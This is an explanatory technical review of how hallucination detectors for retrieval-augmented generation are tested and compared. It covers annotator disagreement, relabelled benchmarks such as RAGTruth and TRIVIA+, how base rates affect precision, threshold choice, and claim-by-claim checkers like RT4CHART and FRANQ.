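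Exact spans take longer to mark, and annotators disagree about where they begin and end. One may mark "30" and another "within 30 days". In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored a single prediction against labels of four sizes, from characters to sentences, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

They also measured how closely people match each other, using 154 English outputs with about eleven annotators each. They treated each annotator in turn as the detector and the majority of the others as the truth, then calculated F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. The average F1 was 0.288 when spans had to match exactly and 0.653 when the score counted shared characters. A detector with a character F1 of 0.65 on such data may therefore be doing about as well as a person. Belikova and Rykov propose a looser measure that gives full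 credit to any prediction inside a labelled span, even a single character, so it should be used alongside a second measure.

Annotators also need a rule for what counts as support. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) criticizes guidelines that leave open how much common sense or outside knowledge annotators may use. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) provides guidelines that settle many such cases. Under these guidelines, a statement is supported if it paraphrases the article or follows from it by arithmetic. Annotators may look up a general term, but not a fact about a particular person, date or event. For example, if an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar but the article gives only the name Docter, the statement is unsupported even though it is true.

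### Who labels, and what happens when they disagree

People make mistakes at this task, especially with long passages. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. Their labels matched 56% of the time. An independent judge then relabelled 537 of the disagreements, and agreed with GPT-4o in about half of them and with the original human judge in only about a third. The human judges had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew.

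For some of the topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but some of the increase probably came from people deferring to the model. Annotators labelling a test set for a detector should therefore not see any detector's output first.

Some test items have no clearly correct label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a review of cases where models' verdicts differed from the human labels in fact-checking benchmarks. Of these, 159 were ambiguous, 117 had the wrong human label, and the models were wrong in only 68. It is sensible to have two people label each item independently, send disagreements to a third, and set ambiguous items aside so they don't affect a detector's score.

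### RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) is the most widely used test set for RAG detectors. It contains 17,790 responses from six models to three kinds of task: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data and customer reviews. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields marked every unfaithful span and gave it one of four labels. The illustrative examples below assume a policy that allows returns within 14 days and says staff may ask for a receipt.

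| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Plainly contradicts the source | Customers have 30 days. |
| Subtle conflict | Changes the meaning through a word with a different force | Staff will insist on a receipt. |
| Evident baseless information | Adds a detail that the source doesn't support | The shop pays for return postage. |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds an inference, opinion or sentiment | Returning shoes is quick and easy. |

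Two annotators labelled each response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, and a third person reviewed the responses where they differed considerably. Annotators marked unsupported details as errors even if the details might be true, but gave these an extra tag so that a team with a looser standard can exclude them.

The annotators found 14,289 unfaithful spans, and 43.1% of responses contained at least one. The rate was 29% for question answering, 30% for news summaries and 69% for business descriptions, where models often mishandled the structured data. Baseless information was much more common than conflict with the source, particularly in question answering. On the same 989 questions, GPT-4 gave 48 unfaithful answers and Llama-2-7B gave 510.

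All six models in RAGTruth date from 2023, so a high score on it doesn't show that a detector can find the errors of current models. However, *CORTEX* (June 2026) still described RAGTruth as the only public RAG collection with human labels detailed enough to test detectors word by word.

### What the original labels missed

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,675 of RAGTruth's test responses to evaluate their own detector, which checks answers claim by claim. A language model first judged every response, and its judgment differed from the original labels on 1,546. Two of the researchers then reviewed those responses independently and discussed any differences.

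The new labels add 3,540 spans. Of the 1,546 responses whose labels changed, 676 had originally contained no marked error at all. The total number of unfaithful responses rose to 1.68 times the original figure. Yu and colleagues sorted the added spans by type:

| Type of missed error | Spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | The source calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria; the response calls it a "common route". |
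| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill; the response gives 100 passengers and 5 crew. |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | A fraternity would have to establish damages in court; the response states that it cannot show financial harm. |
| Interference from model memory | 286 | The plaintiff "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe". |
| Other | 366 | |

Unfaithful claims are easy to overlook when a response stays close to the wording of its source. These errors also affect the scores of older detectors. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to find unfaithful responses, it caught 97.9% of those with labelled errors, but only 46.9% of the responses it flagged had labelled errors. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors that had not been labelled.

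The new labels may have their own bias. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of responses the model flagged and the number whose labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed the label of every flagged response, which suggests they may have deferred to the model. They checked only 70 of the unflagged responses, although more than 98% of the labels they checked were correct. This relabelling could favour detectors that also use language models, including the researchers' own.

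However, an earlier project, RAGTruth++, also found that the original labels missed many errors. Two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the question-answering and summary responses, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. How many errors the original labels missed depends on how strict the new annotators were.

### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to test detectors on longer documents. Its 3,224 answers come from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed large commercial model. The documents average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000, while those for RAGTruth's questions average 1,300 and the longest has 2,800.

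Annotators gave each sentence one of four labels. Supported, Contradicted and Not Mentioned correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutrality. The fourth, Supplementary, covers sentences that make no claim relevant to the question, such as a remark that the answer is based on the article.

An answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence is labelled Contradicted or Not Mentioned. In one example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the correct dates and place but adds that there were more than 50,000 casualties. The source article doesn't include this figure, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful.

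After two rounds of training, each of the 18 annotators was right about 77% of the time. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If there was no clear majority, the researchers added two more, then another two if there still wasn't one. They then dropped the weakest annotators and used three per answer. If three people are each right 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right 87% of the time. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult sentences, so voting helps less than that.

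Agreement remained moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators who checked short general-knowledge answers for Valjakka and colleagues reached 0.808 on a similar measure, but their task was easier because most of the reference answers were only a few words long.

About 35% of the answers are unfaithful, but this isn't the rate to expect on ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues chose questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, since such answers were more likely to contain errors.

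Six detectors were tested. SelfCheckGPT generates more answers and checks whether they agree with the original. The fine-tuned detector is a Mistral-7B model trained on labelled examples. The last two columns show results for documents under 1,000 characters and documents over 5,000.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1, short | F1, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 82.1% | 60.1% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
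| Same judge with three examples | 84.8% | 58.5% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 59.4% |
| Same judge with an optimized prompt | 82.6% | 56.4% | 67.0% | 70.1% | 53.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.8% | 62.9% | 67.5% | 73.9% | 50.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 83.5% | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.0% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 77.2% | 58.1% | 66.3% | 72.5% | 50.4% |

A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 52%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The plain model judge scored highest, and its score fell least on long documents. Its lead may be understated, because Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test answers, while the judge outputs only yes or no and has no threshold to tune. These detectors all use models that are old by late 2026, so the ranking may not hold for newer models.

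#### Errors in the labels

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong labels. They had a model judge label the test answers, with 74.9% accuracy, and scored the other detectors against those labels. The judge with three examples reached an F1 of 92.9% on the model's labels, compared with 69.2% on the human labels. Its prompt was almost the same as the one that produced the labels, so it made many of the same mistakes, and these counted as correct. When detectors are compared on a model's labels, a win by a similar model is therefore suspect.

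Random labelling mistakes have the opposite effect. Flipping 15% of the labels at random lowered the plain judge's measured F1 from 69.4% to 60.9%, although the judge had not changed.

Errors in training labels did less damage, lowering the fine-tuned model's F1 from 66.3% to between 63.1% and 64.3%. Randomly flipped labels lowered it about as much as annotators' real mistakes. If a team can label only a limited number of examples carefully, these results suggest using those examples for the test set.

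### Planted errors

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) defends a cheaper method by pointing out that natural errors are rare and expensive to label. Researchers can instead insert errors into sound text, or tell a model to write a wrong answer, so they know where the errors are without hiring annotators.

Planted errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. In HaluEval, a 2023 dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote wrong answers on request. When Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of detector separately on three datasets, its F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, 67.1% on RAGTruth's questions and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. HaluEval's documents are very short, but that can't explain most of the gap, since the detector reached only 72.5% on the short documents in TRIVIA+. When the researchers plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from its sound ones, while natural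 errors were mixed in with sound answers. The detector trained on HaluEval had probably learned to recognize answers written to be wrong, which doesn't require comparing them with a document.

Planted labels can also be wrong. A model told to write a wrong answer may write a right one, and answers labelled sound may contain natural errors that nobody checked for.

A similar gap appears with images. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can locate errors in long image captions, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. The models ranked similarly on both, so planted errors may still help choose between detectors, but they can't show how many real errors the chosen one will catch. The same applies to tests of reasoning that replace a correct step with a wrong one.

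Training on planted errors can also work. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors that a model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The detector caught all of them, but 20 errors are too few to rule out a true recall below 90%. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews.

### Why precision depends on the error rate

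*HalluPeer* shows how rare errors lower a detector's precision. Flagging 22.1% of 1,141 sound reviews produces about 252 false alarms, so only 20 of roughly 272 flags were correct, a precision of 7%. The detector would still help an editor, who could find every known error by reading 272 reviews instead of 1,161, but it would be useless for rejecting reviews automatically.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of items that really contain errors:

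precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A detector's precision depends on the share of answers that are unfaithful. If 35% of 1,000 answers are unfaithful, as in TRIVIA+, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 315 of the 350 unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 65 of the 650 faithful ones. Its precision is 315/380, or 83%. If only 5% are unfaithful, the same detector catches 45 of 50 and wrongly flags 95 of 950. Its precision is then 45/140, or 32%, so about two out of three flags are wrong.

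A base rate of 5% is realistic, since it is roughly GPT-4's rate on RAGTruth's questions under the original labels, while Llama-2-7B's was 52%. A company that switches its chatbot to a better model can therefore expect its detector's precision to fall, even if the detector works as before. The published accuracy of the plain judge in Chen and colleagues' test implies a false positive rate of about 29%. At a base rate of 5%, the judge's precision would fall from 60% to about 13%.

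*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated citations, gives an even more extreme example. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct.

F1 depends on the base rate too, because it includes precision. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with only about 18% of Chen and colleagues' RAGTruth test answers, judging by their figures. If half the RAGTruth answers had been wrong, and recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same, the fine-tuned detector's F1 on RAGTruth would have been about 78% instead of 67%. The base rate therefore accounts for about a third of the gap in F1 between RAGTruth and HaluEval.

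Some papers report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen sound item. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such measures don't change with the base rate. This makes AUROC useful for comparing detectors across datasets, but it can be high even when precision is poor. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 0.900 for finding the word fragments where hallucinations begin. Only 2.4% of fragments were such starting points, and the detector's PR-AUC, roughly its average precision across thresholds, was 0.330.

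### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors produce a score, and the user decides how high it must be before an answer is flagged. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose that raising the threshold of the detector above cuts its recall from 90% to 60% and its false positive rate from 10% to 1%. For 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| Threshold | Base rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
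|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 315 of 350 | 65 | 83% | 86% |
| High | 35% | 210 of 350 | 6.5 | 97% | 74% |
| Low | 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 | 32% | 47% |
| High | 5% | 30 of 50 | 9.5 | 76% | 67% |

The low threshold has the better F1 when 35% of answers are bad, and the high threshold does when 5% are. A team that picked its threshold by F1 on TRIVIA+ could therefore pick the wrong one for its own product. *HALLMARK* argues that tools rank the same at any base rate. This is true of precision, which depends on the ratio of recall to false positive rate, but the table shows that the ranking by F1 can change.

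F1 also doesn't measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. At a base rate of 5%, the low threshold catches 15 more errors and produces about 86 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed error does at least six times as much harm as a false alarm. A hospital would probably accept the extra false alarms if each took a minute of a pharmacist's time. A shop whose chatbot withholds every flagged answer might not, because it would withhold correct answers from 95 customers. At a base rate of 35%, the low threshold is better even if a missed error does only 0.6 times as much harm as a false alarm.

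The answers used to choose a threshold have to be separate from those used to report the score. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) sets aside 1,000 of RAGTruth's training examples for choosing the threshold. A company also needs a random sample of its own system's answers to estimate the base rate of errors. If 5% of answers contain errors, it would have to label about 2,000 answers to find 100 that do. A few hundred answers are enough for a rough estimate of the false positive rate, because most will be sound, but they would include only 10 or 20 with errors, too few to estimate recall reliably. Adding answers that are likely to be wrong, as Chen and colleagues did, supplies more errors for measuring recall, but the enriched set can't be used to estimate the base rate.

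## Checking an answer claim by claim against the documents

A checker that evaluates an answer as a whole may miss a single faulty detail. Many detectors therefore check one claim at a time. They split the answer into claims, find the passages relevant to each claim, check whether those passages support it, and combine the results.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has retrieved two passages, one from the general returns policy and one from the membership page:

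- Returns policy: "Customers may return unworn shoes within 14 days of delivery. Staff may ask for a receipt."
- Membership page: "Membership is free. Members have seven days longer than other customers to return shoes, and must log in to start a return."

A member asks how to send back a pair of shoes. The chatbot replies: "As a member, you can return unworn shoes within 21 days of delivery. Staff may ask for your receipt. You must log in to start the return. It is free."

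### Splitting the answer

A language model usually does the splitting. Each claim has to make sense alone, because the checker will read it without the rest of the answer. This answer contains four claims:

1. A member can return unworn shoes within 21 days of delivery.
2. Staff may ask for the member's receipt.
3. A member must log in to start a return.
4. Returning the shoes is free.

If the model copies the last sentence as "It is free", the pronoun no longer refers to anything, and the checker may match it to "Membership is free" and pass an unsupported claim. Dropping a condition can instead cause a false alarm. Without the words "a member", the first claim applies the 21 days to every customer, which the returns policy contradicts.

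Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, uses a model to split an answer into claims. The model has to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". It doesn't have the documents at this stage, so it can't adjust the claims to fit them. Yu and colleagues also compared splitting each sentence separately with splitting the whole answer at once. On question answering, splitting by sentence had higher recall (89.2% against 83.0%) and slightly lower precision (73.5% against 75.5%). It also records which sentence each claim came from, so a developer can find the faulty sentence.

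### Finding the relevant passages

A checker can read a few short passages in full. For longer material, RT4CHART cuts the documents into overlapping windows of 25 sentences and compares each claim with each window.

A checker that reads the documents separately will reject the first claim in the example, even though it is correct. The claim follows only from the returns policy and the membership page together. The returns policy alone seems to contradict it, because 21 days is longer than 14, and the membership page doesn't give a total. Small windows make this kind of error more likely. When Yu and colleagues cut the window from 25 sentences to 15, keeping the overlap at 10, precision fell from 77% to 64% and recall barely changed.

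RT4CHART therefore checks every claim a second time against the full text. If a window seemed to support or contradict the claim, the judge gets that window as a hint about where to look, but it must find the evidence again.

The checker also needs every passage that the chatbot had. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that institutions can run on their own computers. The system collects these passages from the search tools named on a list. An early version of the list lacked two of the tools, so a claim that rested on a passage from either one would have looked unsupported.

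### Deciding on each claim

The passages support the first three claims. Neither passage mentions the cost of a return, so the fourth is a baseless claim. It would be a conflict error if the policy included a fee for returns.

A common mistake is to accept a claim because it repeats words from the document. "Free" and "return" both appear on the membership page, which could mislead a weak checker. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) found that this mistake and failing to combine evidence were among their small checker's main errors on general claims. On scientific claims, its most common error was being too cautious. RT4CHART sometimes misses a change in certainty, such as "staff will ask" in place of "staff may ask".

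Many checkers return only "supported" or "not supported". It is harder to separate claims that the documents contradict from claims that they don't address. RT4CHART caught only 41% of the answers that contained a contradiction, and 63% of its contradiction verdicts were right. A team that plans to treat contradicted claims as more urgent than unaddressed ones should separately test how well its checker tells them apart.

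### Combining the verdicts

RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, scores faithfulness as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The chatbot's answer scores 3/4, or 0.75, which is fairly high given that the member may have to pay for postage after reading that returns are free. An unsupported claim also lowers the score less in a longer answer, so an answer with one unsupported claim among twenty scores 0.95.

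RT4CHART uses a stricter rule that fails an answer if any claim is unsupported. This rule is useful for deciding whether to send a particular answer. The ratio of supported claims is more useful for comparing two versions of a system over many answers, provided everyone knows how it was averaged. *MuninAI* averages over answers. If one answer has three claims, all unsupported, and another has twenty, all supported, the average is 50%, whereas pooling the claims would give 87%.

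Under the strict rule, false alarms accumulate across an answer's claims. If a checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a sound answer with ten claims passes with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The checker therefore flags about 26% of such answers. To keep that figure to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of supported claims. If its mistakes clustered in the same answers, it would flag fewer sound answers.

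Some sentences shouldn't count toward the score. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used RAGAS, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model, to score twenty responses that the author had labelled by hand. All twenty scored below 1, including the five labelled clean, and no threshold separated those five from the rest. RAGAS had counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the documents, and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A label for sentences that make no checkable claim, like "Supplementary" in TRIVIA+, would remove some of these false alarms.

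### Classifiers, trained checkers and model judges

Three kinds of model can decide whether the documents support a claim. The oldest are entailment classifiers, which early systems applied to pairs of sentences, one from the document and one from the output. These led to small models trained specifically to check text against a source. AlignScore was trained on several related text-matching tasks, Vectara's HHEM on data that included RAGTruth, and MiniCheck on errors that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose. The third kind is a language model prompted to judge the claim, which needs no further training.

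*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares trained checkers with model judges on four collections of summaries, checking each summary both claim by claim and as a whole. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound items a checker passes and the share of errors it catches. Random guessing scores 50%. For the judges, the last column gives the better score from two prompts.

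| Checker | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.3 as judge | 70 billion | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | not published | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting helped these three small checkers and hurt the larger models. The larger models may have done worse because they can already find a single wrong detail in a short summary, so splitting mainly gives them more chances to raise a false alarm. The judges' prompts also differed between the two columns, which may explain some of the gap.

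Small checkers are still useful when documents must stay on site, which is why *MuninAI* uses a MiniCheck model with under a billion parameters. Before relying on it, the developers tested it on 120 RAGTruth responses. Its AUROC was 0.950 on question answering, the task it was deployed for, but only 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks, so the good result applies only to question answering.

Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck, a compressed language model with 1 billion parameters, to write a short justification before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines eleven human-labelled collections, while a MiniCheck model seven times its size scored 77.4%. Training on the development half of the same benchmark probably helped ThinknCheck. On scientific claims from another source, ThinknCheck scored 64.7% and MiniCheck scored 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.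 Both models were close to guessing on claims that required school arithmetic.

The researchers credit the written justification, because a version trained without it scored only 57.5% on LLM-AggreFact. But that version scored 21.7% on the scientific claims, far below chance. Something else had probably gone wrong, such as answers in an unreadable format, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

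### The strongest results of 2026

LLM-AggreFact's test set has 29,320 claims, each paired with the document it is to be checked against. Because the claims are supplied, the benchmark tests how well a model judges whether a document supports a claim, not how well it splits an answer into claims. According to *HalluGuard* (2025), the leading scores that year included 77.6% for the open model Qwen3-32B and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

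By November 2026, decision models held most of the top places. These models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The best, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reached 79.51% in *GauntletScore* with a system that their company sells. The system splits each claim into parts and gives them to two decision models. It then runs a general-purpose frontier model unless both decision models give a high probability that the claim is supported. The system counts evidence against a claim only if two of the three models agree.

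The difference between first and second place is meaningless, because the 95% confidence interval around GauntletScore's result is about two points wide. On a sample of 2,992 claims, its advantage over its own frontier model was too small to be significant. The models did make different kinds of mistake:

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
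| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| First decision model alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

GauntletScore did best on long news articles with summaries of several sentences. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for the first decision model. In eight of the fifteen cases that only GauntletScore judged correctly, it succeeded because it read the summary one sentence at a time. It did worse on citations from Wikipedia, where it often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial missing detail. A rule that compared the numbers in the claim and the source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

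The improvement since 2025 is only about two points, even though language models advanced a lot in that time. Wrong or debatable labels may be part of the reason. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven collections, every leading system scores about 60%.

These checkers are also too inaccurate for the strict rule. On the RAGTruth portion, GauntletScore wrongly rejected 15.1% of supported claims and the first decision model 7.3%. If these mistakes were independent, the two checkers would flag 81% and 53% of answers with ten supported claims. Some of the rejections are probably correct, because RAGTruth's original annotators missed many errors, but unless most of them are, the true figures would still be well above 26%.

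#### Cheap checkers that let more errors through

The main advantage of decision models is their low price. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial decision model, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, a difference too small to show which is more accurate. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra only 28, but Astra also rejected more supported claims, so their balanced accuracy was similar. Raising Astra's reasoning effort made almost no difference.

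One way to reduce Jev's errors is to rely on it only when its probabilities show high confidence. On the 35% of claims where it was most confident, it passed only 2.1% of the unsupported ones, but something else must then check the remaining claims. In a simulation by Do Rosario and Atef, sending the less confident claims to Astra cut the cost to $2.92 with no measurable loss of accuracy. But sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well, and the combination still passed 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra alone.

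The same pattern appears with whole answers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* reports that Perplexity's Decider and GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, both reached a balanced accuracy of about 82.6% on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. Decider missed 31.5% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Passing the answers Decider was least confident about to a second decision model raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

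The tie depends on RAGTruth's original labels. Yu and colleagues apparently relabelled the same 2,675 responses, and found errors in 676 that the first annotators had left unmarked. Decider flagged only about 55 of the answers originally labelled sound, so it must have missed most of those 676. Under the new labels, its recall would be about 44% at most. GPT-6 Sol flagged about 500 of the answers originally labelled sound, and many of those flags could be correct. The new labels may favour language models, as explained earlier, but the tie is still a poor reason to choose Decider for a team that needs to catch small errors.

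### Showing the judge labelled errors

FaithJudge gives the model judging a summary not only a definition of faithfulness but also other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them and the relevant parts of the source. These examples show which mistakes tend to occur in summaries of that article and how strict the annotators were.

Its developers tested it on FaithBench, which has ten model-written summaries for each of 75 articles. The test is deliberately hard because they picked articles on which existing detectors disagreed. For each summary, the judge saw the labels on the other nine. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with a best score of 68.8% without examples. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. These figures exclude borderline cases. The next comparison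 counts them as errors and adds three sets of RAGTruth responses. All scores are balanced accuracy with the same judge model.

| Test set | Judge without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth question answering | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth business descriptions | 75.1% | 85.1% |

FaithJudge needs people to label several responses to the same source first. This is practical for Vectara's ranking, which gives every new model the same articles. It can't check a live chatbot whose users ask new questions about unlabelled documents. A company could still use it for regression tests by labelling answers to a fixed set of common questions and running FaithJudge whenever the model or prompt changes.

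### How much claim-by-claim checking adds

RT4CHART needs no labelled examples. Yu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, a small model, for about one cent per answer. They tested it on RAGTruth++ and on their own, larger set of relabelled responses.

| Detector | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | RAGTruth++ | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% |
| HHEM | RAGTruth++ | 100% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
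| One prompt to GPT-4o mini | RAGTruth++ | 86.1% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| RT4CHART | Yu and colleagues' set | 78.1% | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| HHEM | Yu and colleagues' set | 89.4% | 60.8% | 72.4% |

Yu and colleagues emphasize the large improvement over HHEM, the best existing detector they tested. The third row, a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini to mark the unfaithful parts, is a fairer comparison for the procedure because it uses the same language model. That prompt reached an F1 of 72.7%, so most of the improvement over HHEM came from the language model. Splitting the answer and checking the windows raised F1 to 74.0%, and the second check against the full text raised it to 77.6%. On the larger set, the second check did not change F1.

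The procedure helps much more with finding the error inside the answer. The F1 for marked text was 40.4% for RT4CHART and 8.1% for the single prompt. Splitting answers into claims is useful for an editor who has to correct them, though a single prompt may be enough for a developer who only wants to block bad answers.

On the larger set, about 59% of responses are unfaithful under the new labels, so a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of about 74%, slightly above HHEM's. The published figures also imply that RT4CHART flagged about 37% of the faithful answers and HHEM about 10%. These false alarms accumulate because of the strict rule.

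A stronger judge doesn't necessarily solve this. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the larger open model GLM-4.7, recall on their own set rose to 99.2%, but precision fell to 66.3%. By the same calculation, GLM-4.7 flagged roughly 73% of the sound answers. On RAGTruth++, the same change raised F1 from 77.6% to 88.7%. They describe the system as robust to the choice of judge, but these are large changes in opposite directions. A team that changes the judge needs to measure the false positive rate again.

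### Should a true but unsupported claim count as an error?

All the methods so far check an answer against the documents. Yu and colleagues do this strictly, counting any claim the documents don't support as an error, even if it is true. In their example, a user asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The provider's documents are the authority on this. The model's memorized information may be about another plan or an old version, and nobody can audit it.

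Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reject this standard. They argue that a correct claim is not a hallucination even if it comes from outside the documents, and that finding false claims matters more than finding unsupported ones. If an answer adds that the Nile is about 6,650 kilometres long and the retrieved passage gives no length, RT4CHART would flag the addition, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues would accept it because it is correct.

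This disagreement is partly about the word "hallucination", but it also affects which answers reach users. FaithBench's annotators gave true but unsupported additions a separate label, "benign". FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passed the other 50, so it follows neither standard consistently.

#### How FRANQ estimates truth

FRANQ, the method that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, uses faithfulness as a step towards estimating truth. It combines three probabilities for each claim:

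P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) × P(true if unfaithful)

FRANQ gets the first estimate from AlignScore, which compares the claim with the documents. The second estimate allows for documents that are wrong and for answers that pick the wrong name from a correct passage. For long answers, FRANQ bases this estimate on the probability that the model gave to the claim's words with the documents in the prompt. For the third estimate, it removes the documents and calculates the probability of the same words again, which measures how strongly the model's memory alone favours the claim. For short answers, FRANQ uses other measures, based on how much the model's answers vary when it answers the question several times.

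The probability of a string of words differs from the probability that the claim it expresses is true, so FRANQ converts one into the other. It learns the conversion from a few hundred claims already labelled true or false, separately for faithful and unfaithful claims, because the same word probability can correspond to a different probability of truth in each group.

Suppose AlignScore gives the claim about the Nile a 0.1 chance of being faithful. If the claim's estimated chance of being true is 0.9 when faithful and 0.95 when unfaithful, its overall estimated chance of being true is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.945, and it passes.

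Many shops offer free returns, so a model may rate "Returning the shoes is free" as plausible without any documents. If the value for the unfaithful case is 0.7 and the other numbers stay the same, the result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. The claim could pass even though the model has no information about this shop's charges. FRANQ doesn't look the claim up but relies on the model's confidence, which is little help with private facts.

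#### How well it works

To test FRANQ on long answers, the researchers had four small models answer 76 questions using passages from Wikipedia. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim for faithfulness and truth, and people reviewed the claims it labelled false or unverifiable. The scores are average precision at finding false claims, for the researchers' recommended version of FRANQ and for the best competing method in each case.

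| Model that wrote the answers | FRANQ | Best competing method | AlignScore alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.075 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.162 | 0.104 |
| Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.061 |

AlignScore scored low, which confirms that checking for support is a poor way to find falsehoods when the model adds many true details. FRANQ always did better than AlignScore, but its recommended version beat every competitor for only two of the four models. Another version of FRANQ came first for Gemma, with 0.150. All the scores are low, so most of the flags would be wrong. On short answers, where errors were much more common, FRANQ came first for all four models, but it never led the best competitor by more than 0.022.

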